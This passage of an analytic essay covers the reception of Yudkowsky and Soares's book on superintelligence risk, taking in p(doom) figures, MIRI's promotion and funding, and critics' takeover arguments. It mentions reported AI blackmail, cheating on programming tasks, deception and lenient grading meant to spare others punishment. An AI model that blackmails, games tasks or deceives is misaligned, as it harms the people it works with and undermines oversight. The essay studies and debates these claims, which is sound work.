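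Yudkowsky deliberately avoids such numbers. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces his complaint that people trade them like astrological signs. He objects that two people can give the same number for completely different reasons, and that most people have never practised calibrated estimation, in which events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. He would rather not turn his own rough intuitions into probabilities. If people must give a number, he wants it to be conditional on what humanity does. He also pointed out that "Death with Dignity" was about improving the log odds of survival and never stated what they were.

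He suggests instead asking people what governments would have to do, at a minimum, to prevent extinction. Several readers found this no clearer. One asked which governments he meant, and another asked how low the risk would have to fall before he considered extinction prevented. A third thought it would be crazy for anyone, especially someone with opinions as firm as Yudkowsky's, to discuss an AI takeover without ever giving an overall estimate of its probability.

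### From a conditional claim to a forecast

The post's author recommends separating the risk if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques from the risk all things considered. The book's central sentence is about the former. If AI could cause extinction only through a superintelligence of that kind, the two are related by

P(extinction) = P(built) × P(extinction if built).

Suppose, using invented numbers, someone gives a 60% chance that a company builds such a system in time for extinction to follow within ten years, and a 95% chance that everyone dies if it does. The overall risk for the decade is 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%. If governments begin serious talks about a halt and the chance of anyone building the system drops to 20%, the overall risk drops to 19%, although the person's 95% estimate has not changed.

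A second person might be 90% sure that a company will build superintelligence but see only a 20% chance of extinction if one does. This person's overall estimate of the risk is 18%, nearly the same as the 19% above, but the two disagree about what would help. Lowering the chance of building it by ten percentage points cuts the risk by 9.5 points for the first person, who thinks superintelligence is almost always fatal, and by only 2 points for the second, who thinks people will probably survive it. This example illustrates one of Yudkowsky's objections to p(doom) and shows why MIRI puts nearly all its effort into preventing anyone from building superintelligence.

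The calculation leaves out superintelligence that people might build by safer methods. Adding a 10% chance of that, with a 20% chance of extinction if it happens, raises the overall risk in the first example from 57% to 59%.

A near-certain conditional claim is bolder than a forecast of 57%, and also much harder to check. If everyone is alive in 2036 because governments agreed to a halt, the forecast will look somewhat too high, but that won't count against the central sentence. To refute that sentence, someone would have to build a superintelligence with something like present methods, and people would have to survive it.

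### The numbers attached to MIRI

Alexander found MIRI "kind of cagey" about its own estimate of the risk, which he judged to be around 95 to 99%. His figure is plausible, since MIRI has said that its research leadership would put the risk at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response. But he did not mention that condition or any time span. If he meant the overall risk, MIRI would have to believe there is at most a 5% chance that anything, including a halt, will save people. That is possible, given how little hope Yudkowsky and Duleba had expressed of winning a halt. The figure fits the book better, though, as the chance of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence.

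In August 2025 Soares told The Times of London that the probability of human extinction from AI was "at least 95%". The Armenian news site PanARMENIAN, in *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), reported that he meant the risk if current trends continue. The Russian news agency TASS, in *Ex-Google, Microsoft engineer says risk of humanity's demise due to AI*, left out that condition and presented his warning about a course people could still change as an unconditional prediction.

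In October 2026 Soares told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50%. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) also quotes him as saying he did not think extinction was inevitable. A year earlier, RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025) reported his view that a child born that day was more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school.

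| Who gave or inferred the figure | Figure | Condition | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, inferring MIRI's view, 2025 | About 95 to 99% | None stated | None stated |
| Soares to The Times, August 2025 | At least 95% | Current trends continue | None stated |
| Soares to RNZ, October 2025 | More likely than finishing high school | None stated | About 18 years |
| Soares to Thompson, October 2026 | Over 50% | None stated | A decade |

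Soares did not necessarily become more hopeful between saying "at least 95%" and, fourteen months later, "over 50%", because the two figures measure different risks. The 95% assumes that people stay on their present path, whereas the 50% also allows for the chance that they leave it, or that nobody manages to build a superintelligence in time. If Soares thinks extinction is 95% likely once somebody builds one, an overall risk above 50% means that he sees at least a 53% chance of somebody building one soon enough to kill everyone within the decade. Both figures are also minimums, so readers can't tell from them whether he changed his mind, or in which direction.

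Other people's figures are just as hard to compare. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and that some people use "doom" for literal extinction while others include lesser disasters. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* warns that many of its entries lack a time span.

A few do match Soares's latest figure in both respects. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at around 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says it is over 10%. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans". His words are as blunt as anything from MIRI, but he uses "could" rather than "will", which is accurate for a 10% risk.

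Soares's most widely repeated remark, that he is not saving for retirement, contains no probability. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* quotes him as telling The Atlantic in 2025, "I just don’t expect the world to be around." He repeated in the 2026 interview that he was not saving, and IBTimes UK and Mint both put this in their headlines. A commenter on the book's announcement had described a similar reaction from their father, who was far more horrified by the missing retirement savings than by hearing that nobody would survive the next couple of decades.

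Soares has not paid into his retirement account for ten years, a choice he made long before he had a book to promote. That is fairly good evidence that he is sincere, but it has no bearing on whether he is right.

### The bus and the cliff

In an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), Soares said that people should read the title as they would a warning that everyone will die if their bus goes over a cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, but he thinks it is sensible to stop the bus before arguing about the exact odds. He also pointed out that the title begins with "if", and that nobody has to build superintelligence.

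This fits the book's statement that it does not exaggerate, as long as Soares thinks the tree is very unlikely. People who shout that the bus will go over and kill everyone can leave out the tree without lying. A MIRI employee defended the word "everyone" on the same grounds in 2024.

The comparison is less useful to someone deciding whether Soares is right, because everyone on the bus can see the cliff and braking has almost no downside. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said there was "zero chance" of AI ending humanity, according to Exame. A worldwide halt would also be extremely expensive. As Soares says, the case for stopping is nearly as strong at a 50% risk as at 95%. It would be much weaker at one in ten thousand. His advice explains how to understand the warning but doesn't settle whether the risk is large or tiny.

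### How MIRI sold it

Months before the book came out, Soares asked readers to preorder it. He explained that bestseller lists rank books by weekly sales, that preorders count towards the first week, and that a good place on the list brings in more readers. Early orders also affect how many copies the publisher prints, and therefore how much stock shops receive and how prominently they display it. His publisher had told him that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of making the list and that 20,000 would be a big deal. At one point the total was reportedly around 5,000.

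Soares also asked people to bring up the subject with friends and family over the summer, and offered to coordinate with anyone with a large social media following. He wanted further endorsements by 30 May, in time to print them on the cover. Supporters spread the request. *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended the book as by far the best explanation of extinction risk from AI that the post's author had read.

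MIRI wanted the book to reach strangers, but most of the people advising it on the cover were already convinced of the risk. Many readers of Soares's announcement hated the cover. One at first thought the book was self-published, and a former graphic designer posted alternatives. Others replied that the publisher's designers knew their trade, and that MIRI should listen to people who buy books at airports, not to LessWrong.

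The endorsers were far more varied. Besides the retired security officials who had responded so well to Soares's requests, MIRI listed the geneticist George Church, the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the writer Matthew Yglesias and the populist Steve Bannon. A commenter on MIRI's collection of endorsements argued that such names matter more than usual for this book because its title makes people wonder whether the authors are cranks, and respected supporters are one of the quickest ways to reassure them. Another agreed, adding that the same names would have had less effect on a book with a milder title. If they are right, the blunt title and the famous endorsers each made the other more useful, and an author without such contacts could not count on the same benefit from a blunt title.

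MIRI reported in December that after publication Yudkowsky and Soares gave interviews to CNN, ABC, NPR, CBS and other outlets. They also appeared on Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's podcasts and talked to the science educator Hank Green. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, made Soares the first guest on his relaunched podcast (Bateman and Soares, 2025, *Will AI Kill Us All?*). Bateman called the proposed freeze controversial and said listeners might be surprised by how many prominent people thought Soares worth hearing. MIRI says the interviews and other appearances drew millions of views in total.

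### What a bestseller list measures

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) reached seventh place on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The book's Apple Books page lists it among the best books of the year in The New Yorker and The Guardian and as an Editors' Choice of Booklist, a magazine for librarians. Audible also put it on its list of the year's best. MIRI says journalists either praised the book highly or dismissed it.

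These places on the New York Times lists show that the book sold well compared with other books at the time, but not how many people finished it or changed their minds. A commenter on the LessWrong post noticed that it had few Amazon reviews and asked what the ranking really meant. Another replied that bookshops take the ranking seriously when deciding what to stock, which is how Soares had justified the preorder drive. Many early buyers came through forums where people already feared AI, so first-week sales partly measure how well MIRI had organised its existing supporters.

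The commenter who disliked the title had predicted that the book could become a bestseller even if the title put off 99% of people, because about 10,000 sales in a week can put a book on the list.

Getting copies to the right people isn't enough either. One reader of the announcement advised MIRI to imitate a Washington think tank that had delivered a new book to each of the 535 members of Congress. Another reader, who had such a book at home with the covering letter to a congressman still inside, replied that the practice is common in Washington and that many of the books end up in charity shops.

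MIRI reported at the end of 2025 that writing and promoting the book had cost far more than it brought in. Yudkowsky and Soares had written before publication that they would not "see a dime" unless it did dramatically better than they expected. MIRI's goal was to raise an alarm, and it reported some encouraging signs of that. It wrote that journalists now routinely mentioned superintelligence escaping human control, that strangers seemed better informed, and that several members of Congress had told MIRI the book had influenced their thinking.

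MIRI said it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. The signs of impact it listed are mostly impressions from its own conversations, in a year when there was also a lot of AI news unrelated to MIRI. MIRI planned to hire someone in 2026 to measure which messages and arguments work. Such measurement would have been useful before the launch, because MIRI could have compared what people believed before and after they read the book.

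### Who paid for the campaign

When MIRI turned from research to campaigning, it did not know how many of its donors would keep supporting it. Alexander, who was giving out grants for AI work in 2024, asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with more prestigious staff or a famous scientist as spokesman. MIRI's answer was "moral clarity."

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and end it with $10 million. Its middle estimate for spending in 2026 was $8 million, so the money would last fifteen months. MIRI wanted enough for two years, or $16 million, so it set out to raise $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's survival, promised to match the first $1.6 million.

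MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that donors gave $1.8 million. With the matching grant, this came to $3.4 million, about 57% of the target. More than $580,000 of it arrived on the last day of the year. The fundraiser was still the most successful in MIRI's history.

About 350 people donated. The 155 who had given before provided 62% of the money, and 195 new donors provided the rest. MIRI had therefore kept a core of loyal supporters through its change of direction and gained a larger number of new ones, though far fewer than one might expect after a bestseller. A fall in cryptocurrency prices may also have reduced donations, because cryptocurrency owners have given generously to MIRI in good years.

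Early in 2026, two large gifts solved the problem. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, more than five times as much as the 350 donors in December. MIRI says its reserves roughly tripled. If it did begin the year with $10 million, the fundraiser and the two gifts would have brought it to about $26 million, enough for more than three years at its planned rate of spending. The campaign's finances were secure but depended far more on a few rich people than on the public it was trying to rouse.

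### From its own book to other people's audiences

MIRI's communications team had grown from two people at the start of 2024 to about seven, including Yudkowsky and Soares. For 2026, MIRI planned to write less and help others use what it had already written, because people seemed more receptive when they heard about the problem from sources they trusted. It also budgeted $3.2 million for outreach, more than for research or running the organisation.

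Some people with their own audiences had already taken up the argument. The careers advice charity 80,000 Hours made two videos about AI before realising that it had been avoiding the main point, the claim that the present path to superintelligence will kill everyone. It made that claim the subject of its third video, *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026). The animation channel Rational Animations based a video on the book's tenth chapter, about why alignment is so difficult.

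MIRI also encouraged people to see *The AI Doc*, a documentary whose makers had interviewed two MIRI staff. The film-makers told MIRI they had sold around 80,000 tickets in the first ten days, more than the average documentary sells in its whole run. MIRI admitted that the film had not reached a critical mass, and wrote a Q&A covering what it thought the film had left out.

Soares took part in a public debate hosted by astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by declaring support for a treaty banning superintelligence. Bourgon talked about AI on Fox News, and MIRI asked the US government to lead a worldwide halt in an article in The Hill, a newspaper about Congress. By mid-2026 the book was available in seven other languages, including Spanish, Japanese and Korean. MIRI expected a Mandarin edition later in the year, which matters because a halt would need China's agreement. One supporter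 had suggested spending $8,000 in 2025 to start the Chinese translation before the English text was final.

MIRI's new project for 2026 was AI StopWatch, which publishes daily news and commentary as text and as a podcast. It complements the book and its supplement with what Duleba had called wave content, which follows the news. It also covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI acknowledged that these topics might surprise longtime readers, but explained that people who do not yet worry about extinction may be more willing to consider its view of the long-term danger if they first find its writers honest about other subjects.

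That is close to the advice MIRI had rejected in 2024, to build credibility on ordinary subjects before raising the alarming one. The approach is still candid as long as the writers believe what they publish and do not hide what they think is coming, and MIRI announced its purpose openly. It is less clear whether the approach will work. The PauseAI campaigner who tried to recruit artists through their own complaints about AI found that they did not go on to care about extinction. MIRI calls StopWatch an experiment, and could learn from it by counting how many readers who come for news about jobs later read about extinction.

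## How reviewers and other AI safety researchers judged the book

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* judged whether superintelligence would kill everyone, whether Yudkowsky and Soares had argued the point well, and whether they were wise to put it so bluntly. Their verdicts were often mixed. Some rejected the thesis but still recommended the book, while others shared the fear of AI but thought the book had served their cause badly.

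### Mixed verdicts

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the online magazine The Argument, starts from the position that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, agreed with the claim in his *Book Review*, except that he put "probably" before "dies". Reason's reviewer, in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, wanted extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim but found thought experiments and unexamined premises. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treated the matter as open.

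*The end is nigh*, a review in The Spectator, called the argument urgent but "not well developed". The reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes complained in a *Book Review* that the cause of AI safety deserved better, and thought Yudkowsky and Soares had never established that a capable AI would come to want anything. Transformer's reviewer was more sympathetic to the message, writing in a *Book Review* that the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read.

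*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended the book's first two parts but advised readers to skip the last, which contains the proposed treaty. The reviewer was not persuaded of the thesis and thought Yudkowsky and Soares had ignored crucial counterarguments, but considered the first two parts the best explanation of the danger available to a general audience.

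General readers liked the book. Soon after publication it averaged 4.8 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads, according to Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like the early sales, these ratings are little evidence of what sceptics thought. The New York Times did not review the book on its own. Stephen Marche covered it there with *The AI Con* and *How to Think About AI* (Simanaitis, 2025, *A.I. Primers*).

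### Why Alexander recommended a book he doubts

Scott Alexander, a blogger who had once asked MIRI why he should fund it, describes himself as a boring moderate with a p(doom) below 25% and good relations with AI companies. He speaks for the incrementalists, who think AI will probably be an exciting technology but see a 5, 15 or 30% chance of catastrophe. They want to keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay competitive, and study what AI systems are aiming at. They would decide what to do next once dangerous AI is close enough to understand. According to Alexander, MIRI thinks this is like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. The "moral clarity" MIRI offered him was an alternative to the incrementalists' uncertainty.

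Alexander noticed that both sides claim to speak honestly without regard for publicity, and that both "coincidentally" think their own message is the better publicity. People who would say the same thing regardless have a motive to believe that it works, so neither side's confidence in its own tactics should count for much without outside evidence.

Much of his review is about why people dismiss the danger. Alexander thinks they reason roughly that if the warning were true it would change everything, but it isn't obviously true and changing everything would be inconvenient, so it must be false. He catches himself dismissing warnings about falling sperm counts and disappearing insects in the same way. He admits that this habit has prevented a good deal of harm. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and a full global response would have been far worse.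 But the habit also left the United States unprepared for COVID, because the media called worries about the virus speculative while it was still confined to China.

Alexander therefore suspects that a convincing book would explain why people who usually dismiss claims that would change everything should make an exception for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares instead put most of their effort into showing that an AI would end up with the wrong goals. Alexander thinks they did this remarkably well, but wonders whether it is the step most people doubt. If he is right about how people dismiss such warnings, a blunter warning won't help much, because these listeners already understand it and have dismissed it along with the other claims.

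Alexander found the story of Sable needlessly dramatic. Its plot depends on a new technique that suddenly makes one AI much smarter. Moderates expect many competing AIs to improve over several years, which would give people time to catch them misbehaving. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had invented a technology that produced the situation they expect and the moderates don't. He wrote that if they think such a jump is likely, they should argue for it, because it is the main point of disagreement.

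Alexander thought the treaty was a proportionate response, given what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and more or less the usual approach to nuclear weapons. But he objected to how bluntly the book described enforcement. He would have called it standard arms control in one line and moved on, because hostile critics love to quote the part about bombing data centres. That wording would have been true, but it would have hidden the force behind the policy, which Yudkowsky said in 2023 that writers should not do. Alexander also wanted more on how anyone would get the major countries to agree to a ban, which the book passes over quickly.

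Alexander ultimately called the book impressive and said he would happily recommend it to ordinary people. He described the strategy behind it as another crazy shot in the dark, but he had been wrong about such a shot before. When Yudkowsky decided some fifteen years earlier to promote his ideas by writing Harry Potter fan fiction, Alexander was among those who gently suggested that this might be a poor use of his time. Hundreds of thousands of people read the story, and Alexander still meets MIT students who admit in private that it led them to AI safety.

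Alexander also pointed out that more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion on AI are against it, for reasons ranging from jobs to cheating in schools. He wondered whether the right book might turn this hostility into a sudden demand to stop AI. He still puts his own effort into moderate requests, such as more openness from OpenAI.

The fan fiction's success is a good reason not to laugh at Yudkowsky's plans, but it is weak evidence that his plan for a halt would work. The fan fiction attracted talented students one at a time, whereas a halt requires rival governments to act together. Some of Yudkowsky's unusual plans have also failed, including MIRI's secret research programme.

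### MacAskill and the cost to other people's work

The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, published a short, mostly negative review on Twitter. He had hoped the book would make the strongest version of its argument and was disappointed. He thought governments were extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed ban, and that a badly designed one could do harm by letting slower developers catch up with the leaders. He also thought the proposal distracted people from other technical and political work.

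Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He took MacAskill to be more or less telling governments to sit back while companies raced to build superintelligence. MacAskill replied in the comments that he did not believe this. He conceded that he had worded one sentence poorly and that his review might have sounded too calm. He wants society to be able to slow AI down later, supports monitoring of computing power, and calls the present situation crazy.

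MacAskill has put the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10%, depending on the definition. He shares a broad outlook with people whose estimates run up to about 40% and who favour what he calls an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. They think many measures would each help a little, and that people should push for most of them now.

MacAskill worries that Yudkowsky and Soares will lead people to neglect the easier gains. He also worries that people might accept bad trade-offs, such as concentrating AI development enough for a small group to seize power, or might decide that a ban lasting decades will never happen and give up. He disagrees with what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but he added that the danger of defeatism would not justify misleading anyone about one's views. He described himself as "pretty agnostic" about whether their message does more good than harm.

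As an example of the harm, MacAskill said that the year before, he had tried to persuade a very rich person to start funding AI safety. The person could have doubled all charitable spending on it and took the danger of an AI takeover very seriously, but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development. They considered this a dumb idea that would never happen and were annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a large part of the reason.

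If he guessed correctly, the article may have cost other groups more money than MIRI has ever raised. But he was reporting a single conversation, and he only suspected where the person had picked up the idea. Bluntness has also attracted donors, including the ones whose gifts secured MIRI's finances in 2026. MIRI receives the money its message attracts, but other groups may lose money when the message puts someone off, and MIRI would probably never hear about it.

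A reader replied that MacAskill's easier gains are not gains at all, since they would be very unlikely to bring the risk of a takeover below 50%. MacAskill answered this kind of argument by asking how anyone could be so confident that other work would be insufficient, when it might include help from AI systems nearly as capable as people and extra time gained by keeping those systems under control. The reader asked in turn how anyone could be so confident such work would succeed that they would go without a halt.

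### What the allies agree on

Buck, who had argued with Soares about SB 1047, objected to Bensinger's misreading. He thought Bensinger's summary was a ridiculous caricature and pointed out that MacAskill had called the risk of a takeover "enormously important". Bensinger said he hadn't noticed the phrase much, and that it could have been a polite way to describe a risk of one in ten thousand. He still thought the review would misinform most readers about where MacAskill and MIRI agree.

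In the discussion, Bensinger said the questions he cares about most include whether a slowdown or halt would be good in principle, whether AI companies are behaving irresponsibly, and whether governments should monitor computing power and become closely involved. By Buck's account, MacAskill seemed to agree with Bensinger on most of these. Bensinger said such questions mattered overwhelmingly more to MIRI than whether the risk is about 20 to 50% or even higher.

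Buck replied that in that case Yudkowsky and Soares had emphasised the wrong claim. They built the book around the claim that superintelligence is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone on present trends, which he and MacAskill both reject. He argued that the weaker claims would justify most of the decisions people need to make, and that reviewers were entitled to respond to the claim the book emphasises. Bensinger accepted this, but added that it would be smart for everyone to stress the shared claims a lot more.

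He also complained that few people seemed to mind how badly MacAskill had misrepresented MIRI. That complaint is fair if MacAskill's review did misrepresent MIRI, but it doesn't address Buck's point. Someone who cares mostly about the weaker claims but titles a book with the strongest one can expect allies to spend their reviews disagreeing with the title.

### Collier on an argument from before deep learning

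In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier was harsher than Alexander or MacAskill. Like Yudkowsky, she belongs to the rationalist community around LessWrong and worries about superintelligence. She knew that some people in the field were recommending the book because they thought anything that makes the public think about AI risk was useful. She disagreed, because people who imagine different kinds of AI takeover will want different research and different laws. She said she cared less about whether the book raised awareness than about whether its arguments were sound, and she concluded that they were not.

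Collier complained mainly that most of the book retells a story Yudkowsky had worked out between about 2005 and 2008. In that story, an AI becomes better than people at AI research and improves itself. Each version is better at research than the last, so the process speeds up until one AI surpasses all of humanity together. Its values change beyond recognition on the way, and it kills everyone. Like the critic under MIRI's fundraising post, Collier objected that the story was still being told even though the technology had changed completely. Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks for years, and has admitted that this was a mistake.

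For example, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people should expect AI to have strange values because companies "grow" it instead of crafting it. She pointed out that Yudkowsky also expected strange values in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AI. If the danger comes from superintelligence itself, she argued, the way companies train today's systems should hardly matter. If it does matter, it may count against MIRI, because those systems learn from human writing.

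Yudkowsky and Soares mention Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier replied that Sydney acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is not very alien, and that such open hostility had become extremely rare among chatbots with hundreds of millions of users. She agreed with them that the methods behind this improvement might fail on much stronger systems. But she found it unconvincing to use today's failures as evidence without mentioning that companies had largely fixed them.

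Collier also objected to the book's treatment of fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump abruptly from below human ability to far above it. The book spends two sentences of its introduction on the idea, but she thought the rest of the argument depended on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. She argued that if AI improves gradually, people can learn from each generation and will in effect get several tries.

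Yudkowsky answered that his argument doesn't depend on fast takeoff. Bensinger illustrated this with a general who receives only one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but there is still a first day on which it is strong enough for a coup, and tests of the general's loyalty before then may not show how he will behave afterward. Bensinger also said that Sable's story describes a gradual takeoff, since the AI is stuck at about human level for much of the plot. He said the sudden improvement at the start, which Alexander had found contrived, was modelled on o3, an OpenAI system that had just done unusually well on a difficult set of puzzles called ARC-AGI.

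The comparison with the general answers the claim that a gradual takeoff would make everything safe. It doesn't show that earlier tests would be useless, since someone who has watched a general handle more and more power for years knows something about his character. How much one can learn from weaker AI therefore remains open. Alexander and Collier, who know the subject well, both thought the story relied on a sudden jump. If they misread it, readers new to the subject probably will too.

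Other readers thought Collier had been unfair. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response on LessWrong, described her review as disappointing and praised Alexander's for criticising the book while keeping the larger picture in view. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, accused her of getting basic facts about the book wrong. He pointed out that the book's online supplement deals at length with the effect of training on human writing. This shows that MIRI had considered the objection, but Collier was reviewing the book itself, which is supposed to contain the whole core argument.

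### The charge that nobody can test the argument

Matthew Barnett made a similar complaint in May 2024, in the first long comment on MIRI's communications strategy. He wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause, far higher than his own estimate. He found their arguments hard to answer because they relied on analogies and metaphors instead of models anyone could check.

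Barnett thought anyone who could confidently make such sweeping claims should also be able to predict something new about the years before the disaster. As far as he knew, MIRI had made no major confirmed prediction in twenty years.

In November 2025 he returned to the subject with his two co-founders at Mechanize, an AI company. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) in response to the new book, partly because critics had told them that their own work would destroy the world. Their company gave them a commercial reason to reject the book's argument, though this doesn't make their objections wrong.

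They asked for a theory of how training works that makes predictions about today's systems. If those predictions held up, people would have a reason to trust the theory about future systems. They did not insist on seeing a hostile superintelligence before believing in one. They also complained that the chapter on why AI would have alien motives offers a dialogue between two extraterrestrials and the story of Mink, but practically no research.

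The book's online supplement lists six pieces of evidence, including an AI that resorted to blackmail, one that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and one that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues pointed out that people do all these things too. They argued that the list fits the theory that AIs have human-like drives better than the theory that their drives are alien, and that such behaviour was rare in any case.

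MIRI argues in its supplement that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its real aims, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but far-fetched without specific evidence. The comparison is imperfect because nobody trained the coworker to hand out cookies, and people know a great deal about why coworkers do so. But it does show the problem with MIRI's position. If hostile behaviour counts for the theory and friendly behaviour doesn't count against it, observation can only strengthen the theory.

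Barnett and colleagues also attacked the comparison with evolution. They argued that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, which makes it more like learning than like evolution. A child who grows up where everyone thinks charging interest is immoral will very probably think so too, and they argued that training should likewise shape an AI's values fairly predictably. Bensinger had already addressed part of this in his reply to MacAskill. He said that training for success tends to produce a mixture of drives that happen to balance out in training but may not elsewhere, and that this point stands without the comparison with evolution, which only illustrates it.

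They did not accept that people get only one try either. They expected AI systems to pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they would be too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to conquer the world, and people could notice problems and fix them. They thought this was already happening, because OpenAI had made its models far more obedient by releasing them, observing what went wrong and correcting it. They concluded that the book's method was closer to theology than to science.

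Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum raised two good objections. The first was that logical arguments matter as well as experiments, because some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, and critics dismiss it as artificial when researchers provoke it in weaker ones. The second was that the dispute over alien motives misses the point, since a superintelligent human might be just as dangerous through ordinary selfishness. The second objection weakens the reply that bad behaviour by AI is merely human, but it gives no reason to think that extinction is nearly certain.

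### Are endpoints easier to predict than paths?

Barnett reported that Yudkowsky usually answers the charge of untestability by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points along the way. Barnett called this a cop-out, because forecasts normally get worse the further ahead they go. Another commenter on MIRI's strategy found the answer quite ordinary, since people can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now.

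A third commenter accepted the climate example but argued that it counted against MIRI. A model that predicts the climate of 2100 also predicts the climate of 2040 and 2070, and nobody would trust it if it didn't. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can tell observers where to look for it next month. People who expected COVID to infect millions within five months also had an idea of how many it would infect within two. They couldn't predict everything, such as the colour of the asteroid or how hard a vaccine would be to make, but each theory gave some predictions of its own about what would happen before the final outcome. The commenter thought it reasonable to ask the same of MIRI.

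Somebody answered with the example of flight. Leonardo da Vinci saw that birds fly and guessed that people would too, centuries before anyone built a working aircraft. He was right about that, though he got most of the details wrong. This is a real exception, but it concerns whether something is possible. Superintelligence may be possible for a similar reason, since human intelligence exists. The claim that it would kill everyone is about what would happen once somebody built it, and the asteroid is a better comparison for that claim.

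Sabien said that MIRI does have intermediate predictions and that they are coming true. He wrote that its staff had warned for years that AI systems would develop drives nobody intended, deceive people, exploit loopholes and pursue crude substitutes for the goals their makers had in mind. When he wrote this, around the end of 2025, researchers had seen examples of each.

How strongly such behaviour supports MIRI's theory depends on how likely it was under rival theories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the behaviour was 90% likely by 2025 under MIRI's theory, and 60% likely under a theory that AI picks up both good and bad human habits. Someone who had given MIRI's theory a 10% chance against this rival should raise that to about 14%. If the behaviour had been only 9% likely under the rival theory, the same person should raise it to about 53%. MIRI would have a much stronger case if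 it had published its predictions in advance, with dates, alongside those of people who disagreed.

When the Changing Lanes reviewer republished the review, a new Anthropic experiment had raised doubts about the review's central claim. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a bad grade would lead to punishment for whoever had produced the transcript. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time. When the researchers said that good grades would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3%. The reviewer thought this might be a sign that AI was beginning to want things, the premise that the book had failed to establish. But wanting to spare someone punishment is rather human, so the result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI will have wants and does little to support their claim that those wants will be deadly.

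### Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster

Another critic in the discussion of MIRI's strategy listed what Yudkowsky had got wrong. He had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI by hand, mocked people working on neural networks, and repeatedly played down the importance of computing power. The critic thought writers whom Yudkowsky had criticised, such as Hans Moravec, had better predicted when AGI would arrive. MIRI's early thought experiments were about wish-granting machines that follow instructions with disastrous results, yet companies had built helpful chatbots that mostly do what people mean.

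Reviewers also pointed to predictions by Yudkowsky that had proved wrong. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, wrote in The Guardian that Yudkowsky had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Collier recalled his prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and noted that AI had already been in that range for quite a while.

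Bensinger recalled that Paul Christiano, a respected alignment researcher known for expecting gradual progress, had bet against Yudkowsky on how fast AI would improve at mathematics. Christiano lost the bet. He had given a sudden takeoff a 30% chance in 2018, and said in 2022 that he might raise it to 50% if he lost.

Sabien, who had argued that the danger doesn't depend on the technology, said that Yudkowsky had always been tentative in his guesses about methods. But a forecaster can't earn trust from predictions that supposedly didn't matter, and without them there is very little record by which to judge Yudkowsky. A neutral reader should probably treat his near-certainty as one informed opinion among several.

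Shariatmadari pointed out that this kind of criticism has limits, because a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial prophet of doom and still be right. He also reminded readers that they have every incentive to disbelieve the book. A poor record is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's percentages less, but it can't refute an argument that others can check.

### How far MIRI is from its allies

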